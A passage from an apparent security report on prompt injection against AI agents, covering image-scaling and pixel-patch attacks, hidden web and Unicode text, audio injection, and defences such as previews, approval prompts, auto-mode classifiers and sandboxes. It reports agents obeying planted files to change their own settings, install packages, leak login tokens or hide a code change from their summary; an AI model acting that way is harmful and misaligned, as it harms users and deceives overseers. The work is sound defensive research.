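Zhao and colleagues' software generates a picture with a lot of fine texture, such as a coral reef or a basket of coffee beans, and hides instructions by building the letters into the picture's larger shapes. At full size, the texture obscures the words. Shrinking the image averages out the texture and leaves the letters visible. This works just as well when the scaling method uses every pixel as when it skips most of them.

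To train the generator, the researchers made batches of 5,000 images, each 512 × 512 pixels. They kept the images whose text the model Qwen2.5-VL could read at 64 × 64 pixels but not at full size, and trained the generator further on these. They then produced 300 test images containing short instructions such as "CLICK DELETE", and asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash to describe each image and any text in it. An attack counted as a success if the model reported the instruction from the small version but not from the full-size one, so the success rate doesn't measure whether models obeyed the instruction.

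| Size after shrinking | Scaling ratio | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 8 | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 4 | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 2.3 | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 1.5 | 5.60% |

At 64 × 64, the four models ranged from 54% to 63%, while an existing image generator that can blend shapes into scenes averaged 41%. Zhao and colleagues call that size a stress test and conclude that the attack needs severe shrinking. The figures support this for 512-pixel images. But every image started at that size, so a smaller output always meant a higher shrinking ratio, and the experiment can't show which of the two matters. Shrinking a 4,096-pixel image to 512 pixels also gives a ratio of 8 but would leave far more room for legible text. The study didn't test that case, which is closer to what happens to a large photograph in a real product.

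The study also had no human judges. It counted an image as harmless if a model failed to read the text at full size, even though a person might have spotted it. It would also count an attack as failed if a model could read faint text at full size that people miss, though an agent's user would be no safer.

A further experiment tested whether agents would act on the text. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o each operated a web page that displayed one of the 300 images beside ordinary buttons and ten controls belonging to the attacker. Gemini mentioned the hidden instruction in 67.67% of runs, up from 37.33% with the baseline images, and GPT-4o in 30.33%, up from 12.67%. Gemini took an action that served the attacker in only 4.00% of runs (12 runs), compared with 2.33% (7) for the baseline, and GPT-4o in 3.67% (11), compared with 1.67% (5). These increases amount to only five runs for Gemini and six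 for GPT-4o.

The task also told the agents to look for hidden text and use the page's controls, which few real users would ask for. The page displayed the images at their full 512 pixels, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from shrinking and how much from that request. But a longer message written for a particular agent might work more often than a two-word command such as "CLICK DELETE". The 4% therefore applies only to this test page and may not be an upper limit.

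*Chameleon*, by Zeeshan and Satti, reports much higher attack success but is weaker evidence. All its results come from one model and 20 images, and some of its numbers are hard to reconcile. Its tables give success rates of 87% and 91% for the two search methods it compares, but its abstract gives 84.5%. The faster method needed 23.4 rounds on average to succeed, and each round queries the model, yet the paper counts only 12.47 queries per attempt. The paper recommends checking whether an image's content stays the same at several sizes, but it does not test any defence.

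Zhao and colleagues tested that idea, along with simpler filters, on a separate set of 100 images and a single model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 68% of the time. Area averaging, a median filter, blurring, JPEG compression and random masking all left the rate between 67% and 69%. This would be expected if the letters are large shapes, because these filters mostly affect fine detail.

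Their own detector, ScaleGuard, did better. It reads the text in the full-size image and in nine smaller copies, made at three sizes with three scaling methods. If words missing from the full-size image keep appearing in the smaller copies, it rejects the image. On 70 new attack images, ScaleGuard cut the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. The researchers then trained the generator on images that had slipped past ScaleGuard and tried again with 40 more. ScaleGuard cut the success rate of these from 42.5% to 15.0%.

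ScaleGuard is a real improvement, but roughly four in ten of the attacks that would have worked without it still got through in the first test (17 of 43), and about a third in the second (6 of 17). The attacker had only one round of practice, and a determined attacker could take many. Under a stricter rule for deciding whether the model had read the text, only seven attacks in the second test succeeded without ScaleGuard, which is too few to show that it helped.

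ScaleGuard rejected none of the 110 harmless images, but with a sample that small, the true rejection rate could still be nearly 3%. It also has to examine ten versions of every upload, and the paper does not report how long that takes.

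## Would users be safe if they saw what the model sees?

A preview would expose both kinds of image from the last section because the user would see the hidden picture or writing in the shrunken copy. It helps much less when a person and a model read the same input differently, and it doesn't help at all if nobody looks at the preview.

### What a faithful preview has to show

A preview is faithful if it shows the input after the last change the software makes to it. Vertex AI Studio's preview is not faithful, because it shows the original image. Users would arguably be better off with no preview, since this one suggests that there is nothing to worry about.

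Users would find it hard to misread an accurate preview of the images Trail of Bits made. Shrinking turns the dark areas of the photograph red and leaves the letters black, so the preview would show a command in black letters on a red patch.

A preview has to cover more than resizing. Software may also crop an image or cut it into tiles, and the preview should then show the crop or every tile. With a web page or a PDF, the software often extracts the text and discards the layout, so the user needs to see the extracted text rather than the page. With a recording, the user needs to hear the version the software converted for the model. Some products send the model both a picture of a page and its text, and their previews should include both.

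Developers who send images to another company's model can preview their own changes to an image but not the provider's. The preview window can also hide text by shrinking the image further. If it fits a 1,024-pixel image into a 300-pixel box, letters 10 pixels high become about 3 pixels high, which is too small for the user to read even though the model can read them in the larger image.

### Pixel changes that mean nothing to a person

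Some agents control a whole computer by taking screenshots and sending mouse clicks and keystrokes. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) attacked such agents with malicious image patches, which are pictures with small pixel changes that steer the model. The attacker places the patch where a screenshot will capture it, such as in a desktop wallpaper or a social media post. In the experiments, the patch covered about a seventh of the screen.

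To make a patch, the attacker's software adjusts the pixels a little at a time, within a fixed limit, and measures how likely the model is to output a program the attacker has chosen. It stops when the model gives each successive piece of that program a probability above 99%. The software accounts for the agent's resizing, so the patch still works after the agent shrinks the screenshot.

The researchers used Windows Agent Arena, a test environment from Microsoft, with agents built on Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision models. One target program filled up the computer's memory and the other opened a pornographic website. Patches made for a single task and screen always worked on that combination but never on a new screen layout. The researchers then made patches using 12 tasks and 12 screens at once, which worked much more widely:

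| What the agent faced | Success with no randomness in the output | Success with normal randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and screens used to make the patch | 100% | 90–93% |
| New tasks and screens | 100% | 75–90% |
| New tasks and screens, and different software for labelling the screen | 40–98% | 24–71% |

An attack counted as a success only if the model's output matched the attacker's program exactly. The ranges cover both programs and both patch positions.

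A preview would be useless against this, because the user would see a screenshot with the same wallpaper that had been there all day, while the model would respond to pixel values that people don't consciously notice.

The attack requires access to the model's internal parameters, which are public for Llama but not for the leading commercial models. A patch made for three versions of Llama 3.2 worked at least 92% of the time on those three and failed on a fourth. When the study came out, Scientific American's *The New Frontier of AI Hacking* reported that there were no known cases outside experiments.

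Keeping a model's parameters secret protects less than it might seem to, though. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7% on five commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all described an altered photograph of a pizza as if it showed elephants and their surroundings. Both attacks make a model misidentify what an image shows, which is a less strict goal than making it output an exact program. They could still mislead an agent that assesses photographs for insurance claims, and the person checking the preview would see nothing wrong.

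Some pixel attacks are easier to spot. *MIRAGE* (2026), which covers attacks on web agents, says users can easily detect an earlier method that adds noise to the entire screen. It also acknowledges that its own patches can stand out against plain, light backgrounds. These are the researchers' judgements of example screenshots.

### Small, faint and wordless instructions

Attackers can also write an instruction in ordinary letters and hope the user overlooks it. Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues, writing for Cisco, tested how small or distorted such text can be before models stop reading it. They rendered 1,000 harmful requests as black text on white images, each 1,024 pixels square, and sent them to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral-Large-3 and Qwen3-VL-4B. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained anything that would help with the harmful request, so the success rates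 don't show how often an agent would be hijacked. The findings on legibility should still apply to agents.

With letters 6 pixels high, the success rate ranged from 0.3% to 24% depending on the model. It rose quickly as letter height increased to 10 pixels and then levelled off, which suggests that models start to read text reliably at about 8 to 10 pixels. Heavy blurring cut Claude's rate from 16.4% to 0.7%, while moderate blurring left Mistral's almost unchanged at 73.5%. Rotating the text by 30 degrees roughly halved the rate for every model except GPT-4o, whose rate fell only from 7.7% to 6.1%.

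This is fairly good news for previews, because the conditions that made the models fail would also be difficult for people. A person can read 10-pixel letters on an ordinary screen if the preview is at full size and they look in the right place.

Camouflage involves a similar trade-off, because text that blends into a picture can also be harder for the model to read. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) tested bright purple text in photographs, and 303 of 800 attempts succeeded at the largest size and 214 of 800 at the next size down. It also tested letters coloured to match their surroundings. One version did not work consistently because the contrast was too low for the model. Text in a single colour, averaged from a smooth area of the picture, was easier for the model to read and still blended into the background.

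Software could list any words it finds in an image so that the user doesn't have to look for them, but this wouldn't reveal an instruction without words. NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI* describes picture puzzles that models turned into code. A printer, a person waving and a globe became a program that prints "Hello, World". A cat next to a document became "cat", the Unix command that displays a file's contents, and a bin next to a document became a command to delete a file.

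A preview would clearly show everything in these pictures, including the cat and the document, but few people would see a command in them. NVIDIA gives demonstrations rather than success rates, so it is hard to say how often the attack would work on an agent busy with another task. The company concludes that filtering inputs can't keep up with such attacks and that developers should check the model's output before anything runs.

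### Text that never appears on the screen

Web pages contain a lot of text that browsers don't display, and the software that extracts text for a model may keep it. *Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) tested this with a fake council page about bin collections. The page gave the price as £52 a year and contained six instructions for AI agents, five of them concealed. One was to say that the service was free, and others were to run a command or email out configuration files.

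The extraction software dropped two of the six instructions, one in a comment in the page's code and one in the description of an image. The other four reached the model as ordinary text, including white text on a white background and a block hidden by the page's styling. A preview of the extracted text would have shown the user all four, while a screenshot would have shown only one, a visible note addressed to AI assistants. The agents gave the right price on all three routes that Saxton tried, reported the instructions as untrusted and ignored them, but this was a test of one page on one person's home system.

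Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, found the same kind of concealment across the web. They searched 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl, added results from two search engines for internet-connected servers, and confirmed 15,387 injected instructions. About 87% were invisible to people. More than half were in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends with a page, which browsers don't show. Many were site owners' attempts to disrupt or detect AI agents, such as an instruction to return random numbers, so a preview would often alert users to a nuisance rather than an attempted theft.

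The team then gave 100 of these pages to 13 models in four formats and asked for a summary:

| What the model received | Followed the hidden instruction | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text extracted from the page | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The errors occurred mainly because the longer formats exceeded some models' input limits, so the low rates in the last two rows partly reflect models that failed to answer. Even so, models obeyed most often when given plain text, probably because extraction removes the signs that a passage was hidden. This is a problem for previews, because plain text is also the easiest format for a person to check. HTML keeps those signs, but hardly any user would read a page's code to find them. A preview could show the extracted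 text and highlight whatever the original page did not display.

PDFs have a similar problem. A PDF can contain a layer of text separate from the picture of the page. This layer makes scanned documents searchable, but its text doesn't have to match the picture. Some agents extract this text, while others convert the pages to images, so the preview has to show whichever one the agent receives.

With emails, the user may see only the agent's summary. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Barracuda described an invoice email with a hidden block that told the AI to add a fake urgent task to change a supplier's payment details. Barracuda recommends removing hidden elements and invisible characters before the content reaches the model. Removal is better than a preview if the product can do it without losing anything it needs, because it doesn't depend on the user.

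Invisible Unicode characters can defeat even a preview of the extracted text, because an ordinary text box doesn't show them. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) tested two ways of writing with them. The first replaces each letter with an invisible counterpart. The second spells each letter with eight invisible characters that stand for ones and zeros, so the 12-character message "Reply VIOLET" takes up 96. A preview would have to mark such characters, and preferably decode them, except where they are used legitimately, as some are in emoji and several Indian scripts.

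Graves hid messages in trivia questions and counted how often five models gave the hidden answer instead of the right one. The results depended heavily on the help they had:

- With no tools and no hint that a message was there, at most 1.1% of answers followed it.
- With a tool for running code but no hint, the rate was between 0% and 11%.
- With the tool and instructions for decoding the characters, it reached 98–100% in the most susceptible cases.

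An attacker who controls only a document can't normally add decoding instructions to the developer's prompt, so the lower figures are closer to the usual risk. The attacker could put the instructions in the document's visible text, but then the user might see them.

Differences in set-up may also explain why results vary between tests. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* reports that the security company FireTail found Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek vulnerable to invisible characters, while ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted them. In Graves's tests, however, Claude Opus 4 followed every message written in the first method once it had the tool and a hint. Google told FireTail that the problem was not a security bug because it could only lead to social engineering (tricking a person). This argument is less convincing when Gemini can read the user's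 Gmail.

### Sound

In its Black Hat Europe talk, Trail of Bits raised audio as another route for injections, which could work through resampling. Suppose a recording has 48,000 samples a second and the software keeps every third one, leaving 16,000. The new recording can only represent tones up to 8,000 hertz. Unless a filter removes higher tones first, a tone of 21,000 hertz, which almost nobody can hear, becomes one of 5,000 hertz (21,000 − 16,000), which is easy to hear. This is the same aliasing that affects shrunken images, and a user who listened to the resampled version could notice it. To notice an injection that relies on dithering, the user would likewise need to see the image after the software has added the dots.

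Other audio attacks work even when the preview is faithful. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes recordings altered so that the changes resemble a room's natural echo. As with image patches, the attacker uses a model's internal parameters to find changes that produce a chosen response. Because the attacker can't know what the user will ask, the researchers made each recording using 100 sample user requests and tested it on 100 new ones.

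Average attack success rates across 13 models and six kinds of misbehaviour ranged from 79% to 96%, although one older model, SpeechGPT, was much harder to attack. Recordings the researchers made on their own computers also worked on commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft, which searched the web, downloaded files and emailed user information without permission. Both companies offer public models closely related to their commercial ones, so attackers can practise on the public models.

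A person who played such a recording would hear speech or music with some echo. The researchers measured distortion against a copy of the original that already had a natural echo, so their figures exclude the echo itself. Someone who knew the original might notice a difference, but would have no reason to think the recording contained a command.

### Who would look?

A preview that makes an attack obvious helps only if somebody looks at it. An agent that works through a website may take a new screenshot after every click. Checking 200 screenshots at five seconds each would take nearly 17 minutes, which may be longer than doing the task by hand. Scheduled agents often run with nobody present.

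The software also has to wait for the user to respond before it continues. If Gemini CLI had displayed the shrunken image and carried on, the calendar data could have been stolen before the user finished reading the command. But waiting turns every preview into a kind of approval prompt, and people tire of those.

Few studies have tested whether people notice injected instructions. The three below all examine people supervising agents, and none of them tests a preview.

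*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to answering this question. In the study, 303 people did realistic tasks with the help of an agent, such as choosing between job applicants or managing an inbox, without being told that an attacker had compromised it. In one scenario, a hidden note in a CV biased the agent's recommendation. Only about 26 participants (8.6%) noticed that anything was wrong, and about 8 (2.7%) correctly identified the attack. Three-quarters had said they were confident of spotting AI risks.

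These figures are bad, but they don't show that previews fail, because the participants mostly saw an agent's work after the attack. A preview that displayed the hidden note might have alerted many more of them. However, Li and colleagues found that security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent, apparently because they took the warnings as a sign of openness. Warnings worked better if they interrupted the task and were easy to check.

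A study of ordinary agent mistakes gives some further evidence. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent that sometimes made errors the automatic checks did not catch. Participants fixed the error in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 35 cases in the study, the participant ran a test or other check that revealed the error, and in 30 of those they recognised it. So participants usually understood the evidence once they saw it, and the harder part was thinking to look for it. A preview could help with that part, though these participants were actively checking code and were probably more alert than someone glancing at a receipt.

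That alertness may not last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors in the task right after one where the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but users of previews would face much longer runs of harmless files.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) is somewhat more encouraging. Participants either used manipulative websites themselves or supervised OpenAI's Operator agent by watching a recording of it using them, which they could pause or reject. The paper reports that supervision helped in 14 of 16 tasks, but its table shows that supervisors avoided the manipulation more often than unaided users in only ten. In four others, everyone in both groups avoided it, and in the remaining two the supervisors did worse. Many supervisors succeeded by stopping the agent when it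 did something unexpected, without identifying the trick. They also tended to watch only the part of the page the agent was using, so they could easily miss an instruction in a corner of an image.

### What previews are good for

Previews are still worth having, and they are easy to add because the software has already processed the image or extracted the text and only needs to display it. Someone who uploads one receipt at a time can check the shrunken version in a couple of seconds, which would stop the Trail of Bits attack if they read it before the model processed it.

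Saved copies of the model's input are also useful after something has gone wrong. An investigator who had only the original upload from the Gemini CLI demonstration would see a harmless picture and have to work out how the software had resized it. A saved copy would show the command immediately. For an image patch or an altered recording, the investigator could run the saved input again and see whether the model misbehaves. The copies would contain any private material users had uploaded, so the company would have to protect them and delete them after a reasonable time.

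Software can also do some of the checking. ScaleGuard already compares versions of an image, and a similar program could compare the text a web page displays with the text the model receives. It would raise some false alarms, because ordinary pages contain hidden menus and screen-reader labels. It would also miss the picture puzzles and most pixel attacks, because in those cases the user and the model receive the same picture.

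## Do trust settings and approval prompts stop an injected instruction?

An approval prompt can stop an injected tool call from any kind of file, but only if the user reads it and refuses. A trust setting weakens this protection by removing a question the user would otherwise have to answer.

### Four kinds of permission

Coding agents commonly have four controls, and people often confuse them:

| Control | What it decides | How long it lasts |
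|---|---|---|
| Trusting a folder | Whether the agent loads the settings and instruction files it finds there | Until the user withdraws it |
| Trusting a tool server | Whether calls to that server's tools run without a question | Until someone changes the settings |
| Allowlisting commands | Which commands the agent may run, often without a question | Until someone removes the rule |
| Approving a single action | Whether one tool call goes ahead | Once |

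A project folder can contain files that configure the agent, so a developer who trusts a stranger's project also accepts the stranger's settings. Refusing to trust the folder blocks those settings, but the agent may still read other files there, any of which could contain an injection.

When people decide whether to trust a tool server, they probably consider whether the company behind it is honest. In the Gemini CLI demonstration, Zapier was honest and its server did what the agent requested, but the attacker's image had misled the model making the requests.

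An allowlist can be narrow or very broad. In Gemini CLI, the entry `run_shell_command(echo)` is meant to permit only echo, a command that prints text. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the rule `Bash(python:*)` permits any Python program, including one that deletes files or sends them to a stranger.

Approving a single action is the narrowest of the four, but Claude Code's prompt also has a "don't ask again" option, which turns one decision into a lasting rule.

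### The dispute over Gemini CLI

Google replied that the demonstration had not revealed a vulnerability in Gemini CLI's default configuration, because the user must first override a safeguard. Trail of Bits argued that coding agents still lack sufficiently secure defaults. In this case, Zapier's default configuration had turned off the approval prompts.

Google is right about Gemini CLI, which normally requires the user's approval before it calls a server's tools. The demonstration doesn't show that the attack would have worked with that requirement in place. Companies also need some limit on what they call a vulnerability, since users can make almost any agent unsafe by switching off its protections.

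But Google's argument depends on the user having made a deliberate choice. Someone who follows the standard set-up to connect a calendar may never notice the one line that turns off all approval prompts for that server. If they don't, the integration's default determines whether they are asked for approval.

Trail of Bits therefore has the better argument about what should change. The integration could leave the setting out, and Gemini CLI could ask for confirmation the first time it loads a configuration that contains it. Google's reply also doesn't address the image. A user who knowingly trusts Zapier has not agreed to let the agent follow instructions in a picture.

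Anthropic and Microsoft made a similar argument in 2026, when Forever Security reported flaws in the browsers built into several coding tools. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes a malicious project that looks like a dull financial report. The developer asks the agent to set it up and clicks a link the agent displays. The linked page could read files anywhere on the disk, including the keys developers use to log in to other computers.

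Both companies declined Forever's reports because the developer had agreed to trust the project folder. But Anthropic accepted a report that Noma Security filed a day after Forever's. Microsoft's VS Code and OpenAI's Codex still had no fix on 29 October.

The trust argument is weaker here than in Google's case, because a developer who trusts one project has not agreed to expose the rest of the disk. VS Code and Claude Desktop were already supposed to confine such pages to the project folder, but the check missed background scripts that the page could start.

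Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research, said that "everyone just hits 'Trust'" because the agent is unusable otherwise, and that the prompt gives no protection. That is a little overstated, because the prompt might still stop someone who opened an unfamiliar folder by mistake. But clicking "Trust" is poor evidence of consent when people have to do it before they can do any work.

### Trust when nobody is there

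Companies also run agents in automated workflows, where no user is present to answer prompts. Two of Gemini CLI's controls failed in such workflows, according to GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (24 April 2026), which gave the problem the maximum severity score of 10.

One flaw was that Gemini CLI, when run without a user, automatically trusted the folder it was working in and loaded the settings there. If a company used it to review code changes submitted by the public, a stranger could include a settings file with malicious environment variables (named values that programs read when they start) and use them to run code on the company's machine. Because this attack doesn't depend on persuading the model, a model that ignored every injected instruction would not have prevented it.

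The other flaw was that Gemini CLI ignored the detailed rules in its allowlist when run in automatic-approval mode (`--yolo`). An entry meant to permit only `echo` permitted every shell command. Google recommended a strict allowlist for workflows that sort issue reports from the public, so developers who followed that advice could believe they had a protection that wasn't working.

Google fixed both flaws in Gemini CLI 0.39.1 and 0.40.0-preview.3, and in version 0.1.22 of run-gemini-cli, its add-on for GitHub workflows. Gemini CLI now requires explicit trust before it loads a folder's settings, even with no user present, and it applies the allowlist in automatic-approval mode. Some existing workflows stopped working properly as a result. Developers can restore folder trust with a single setting, but according to the advisory, they should also harden any workflow that handles untrusted inputs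 against malicious content. Developers who only want to get a broken workflow running again may be tempted to skip that work.

A broken allowlist can let an attacker do much more than run one command. Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* describes how the company's researchers used a malicious GitHub issue to run commands in Google's own Gemini CLI workflow, then gained broad control of a Google Cloud project. Google said the project was a dedicated sandbox for sorting issues, but its official setup for other developers created the same excessive permission.

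### Trust in files that arrive later

Trusting a folder can also cover files added after the user agreed. In October 2026 Forever Security reported finding an AGENTS.md file in a customer's Downloads folder. Developers use files with this name to give coding agents instructions about a project, but this one told the agent to install a malicious software package. Forever's product blocked the installation.

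Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* explains that a website can save a file to Downloads without a click or permission. Operating systems prompt the user before running a downloaded program, but that protection doesn't cover plain text files.

Codex ignores an AGENTS.md in a folder it doesn't trust, but anyone who has already used Codex in Downloads has made that a trusted folder. When the researchers started Codex there and gave it any task, it first changed its own settings and then installed the package. This happened in more than 90% of attempts, most of which used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator. The new settings applied to every project on the computer, so the attacker's command would run in every later Codex session. The file's length and dull, routine tone seem to have helped the attack, because Codex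 refused a short request to install a package.

Claude Code was harder to fool. The researchers wrote a different file for it, CLAUDE.md, which presented a settings change as setup for a company's internal gateway. The change sent the user's requests and login token to the attacker's server. Claude Code normally asks a person to approve such changes and often refuses suspicious ones, but it made this one about half the time. In about a fifth of tests, the researchers could also run code in the same session.

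These figures aren't a fair comparison of the two products, because the files and the attackers' goals differed. They also apply only to people who start an agent in a folder that already contains a malicious file. But Forever found that about half of its customers ran a coding agent in Downloads, where such a file could end up.

Forever says there is nothing for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch, because an agent that obeys its folder's instruction file is doing its job. This seems too generous to both companies, since an agent could refuse to trust Downloads at all, or ask again whenever an instruction file has appeared or changed since the user gave permission.

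OpenAI had a better reason for not acting on an earlier report. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a malicious code library that wrote its own AGENTS.md, telling Codex to add a five-minute delay to programs and omit the delay from its summary of changes. OpenAI concluded that this added little to the existing risk of a compromised library, which can already run code. That reasoning doesn't apply to a website that saves a text file to Downloads, because the website starts without that access.

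### How carefully do people answer?

An approval prompt at least gives a person the chance to refuse a particular action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. The company had earlier reported 93% in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

High approval rates don't prove that people are careless, because most of the actions are probably safe. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, although they may do so simply because they dislike the approach.

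An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives a clearer answer. The testers worked on a coding task without knowing which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated replacement for most prompts, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic's figures imply the following breakdown:

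| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If every command had needed approval from both, the two together would have stopped 943, only six more than auto mode alone.

The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than developers protecting real projects. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make auto mode the default. But low stakes alone don't explain why the testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A likely cause is approval fatigue, in which people stop reading because there are so many prompts. It is also possible that the people who clicked fastest were the ones who reached 50 prompts.

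Approval prompts may not help much. In 2025, Tracebit showed that a misleading display in Gemini CLI helped malicious commands run without the user's knowledge. In Forever's attack on Cursor, a web page showed a harmless-looking "Start setup" button with a command for the agent hidden behind it. The agent asked to run the command, and the user only had to press Enter once to approve it. Cursor has since fixed the flaw.

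Many people avoid the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing certain shell commands to run without a prompt. By Anthropic's count, 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for languages such as Python that permit nearly as much. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. This weakens Google's argument that a user has to override a safeguard first, because overriding safeguards is common.

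### Automated approval

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026. It lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without further checks. A separate model, the classifier, examines riskier actions such as shell commands and web requests. It first decides quickly, with instructions to block if in doubt, then reasons more carefully about anything it would have blocked. Auto mode also ignores broad rules that would let commands skip the classifier.

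The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the files the agent has read or the agent's explanations. Suppose a hidden instruction tells the agent to send a file of passwords to a web address "for validation". The classifier doesn't receive that excuse, but it does receive the tool call, and sending passwords to an address the user didn't mention is reason enough to block it. A separate scan checks incoming content for injections and warns the agent about them.

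In Anthropic's early tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic says auto mode is not a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

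Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later tested auto mode with attacks inserted into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But the sessions were not randomly assigned to each mode, so part of the difference may come from the kinds of work people did in each.

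Another commissioned evaluation, by Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection directly. It ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. This is weak evidence for automated approval, because Anthropic's latest models had an average attack success rate of only 0.09% even with permission checks bypassed, which left auto mode almost nothing to stop.

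In Codex, automated approval cut successful attacks by more than two-thirds. GPT-5.6 Sol had an attack success rate of 19.03% with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, Codex's automated approval. About 42 in 720 attacks still succeeded with Auto-review. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after the test, so the current figure may be different.

Attacks designed for a particular task can still get through. The AI Now Institute showed that instructions planted in a code library could make Claude Code and Codex run malicious code in their automated-approval modes. ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against* describes how the user asks for a security review of the library, whose documentation presents the attacker's program as part of the routine security tools. The agent then runs the program without asking for approval, probably because running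 a security tool seems to be part of the user's request.

AI Now fooled Claude Sonnet 5, among other models, even though it had resisted every attack in the Trajectory Labs evaluation. Trajectory's attacks had been optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so their failure doesn't show how the product would fare against an adaptive attacker.

### Which actions merit a prompt?

An approval prompt is most useful when the action could do serious harm and is rare enough that people still read the prompt. The user also has to be able to judge the action from what the prompt shows. An ordinary user can decide whether to send a calendar to an unfamiliar address but may not know whether a long shell command is safe.

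On that basis, an agent should ask before it does any of these things:

- sends private data to a recipient the user has not named
- spends or transfers money
- deletes or publishes something in a way that the user can't reverse
- installs or runs software that it found in untrusted content
- changes its own settings, permissions, or list of trusted folders and servers

Reading a file or making a reversible edit inside a project usually doesn't need an approval prompt, and unnecessary prompts use up the user's attention. In the Gemini CLI demonstration, the user would have learned little from a prompt before the agent read the calendar, but a prompt before it sent the email could have shown the attacker's address and the calendar entries. The software should take those details from the tool call, because a hijacked model could write a misleading description. Marking Zapier's server as trusted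 should not turn off the prompt before sending email.

Both of Forever's instruction-file attacks began with a change to the agent's own settings. Such a change can outlast the session and redirect later work, so trusting a folder should never be enough to authorise it.

Google's current design for Gemini follows a similar principle. *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes an automated check that examines proposed actions and is designed to require explicit confirmation before high-impact ones. For some sensitive steps, Gemini hands the browser over to the user. People probably pay more attention when they carry out a step themselves than when they click "approve".

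When an agent runs with nobody available to answer an approval prompt, the software should refuse the action. In that situation, Claude Code ends the process if the classifier keeps blocking the agent's actions. Even when a user is present, a prompt is weak protection against the most dangerous actions, since most testers approved a plainly dangerous command. Anthropic designed auto mode never to approve sending secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

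## What does a sandbox prevent, and what does it leave possible?

A sandbox stops a hijacked agent's commands from touching files or contacting addresses outside set limits, regardless of the model's output, but it can't prevent misuse of what those limits allow. The Gemini CLI calendar theft needed only a connection the user had deliberately set up, so a sandbox alone would not have prevented it.

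### How a sandbox enforces its limits

A program has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or a network connection. A sandbox makes the kernel apply stricter rules to one program and any other program it starts. If an injected instruction persuades the agent to run a command that tries to open a forbidden file, the kernel still blocks access to the file.

An agent's own software can also check commands before they run. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, by NVIDIA's AI Red Team, explains that this isn't enough because an approved script can start a second program that the agent's software never examines. The kernel applies its rules to both the script and the program it starts.

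Sandboxes often limit network access with a proxy, a relay program that runs outside the sandbox. In Claude Code's sandbox, commands can reach the network only through the proxy, which checks each requested address against an allowlist.

There are four common types of sandbox:

| Type | How it separates the agent from the computer | What the two still share |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system rules (Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap on Linux) | The kernel refuses requests that break the rules | The kernel and any files the rules leave open |
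| Container (Docker, Podman) | The agent gets its own set of files | The kernel and any folders the user connects |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | A second kernel, running as an ordinary program, handles the container's requests | A much smaller part of the main kernel, and connected folders |
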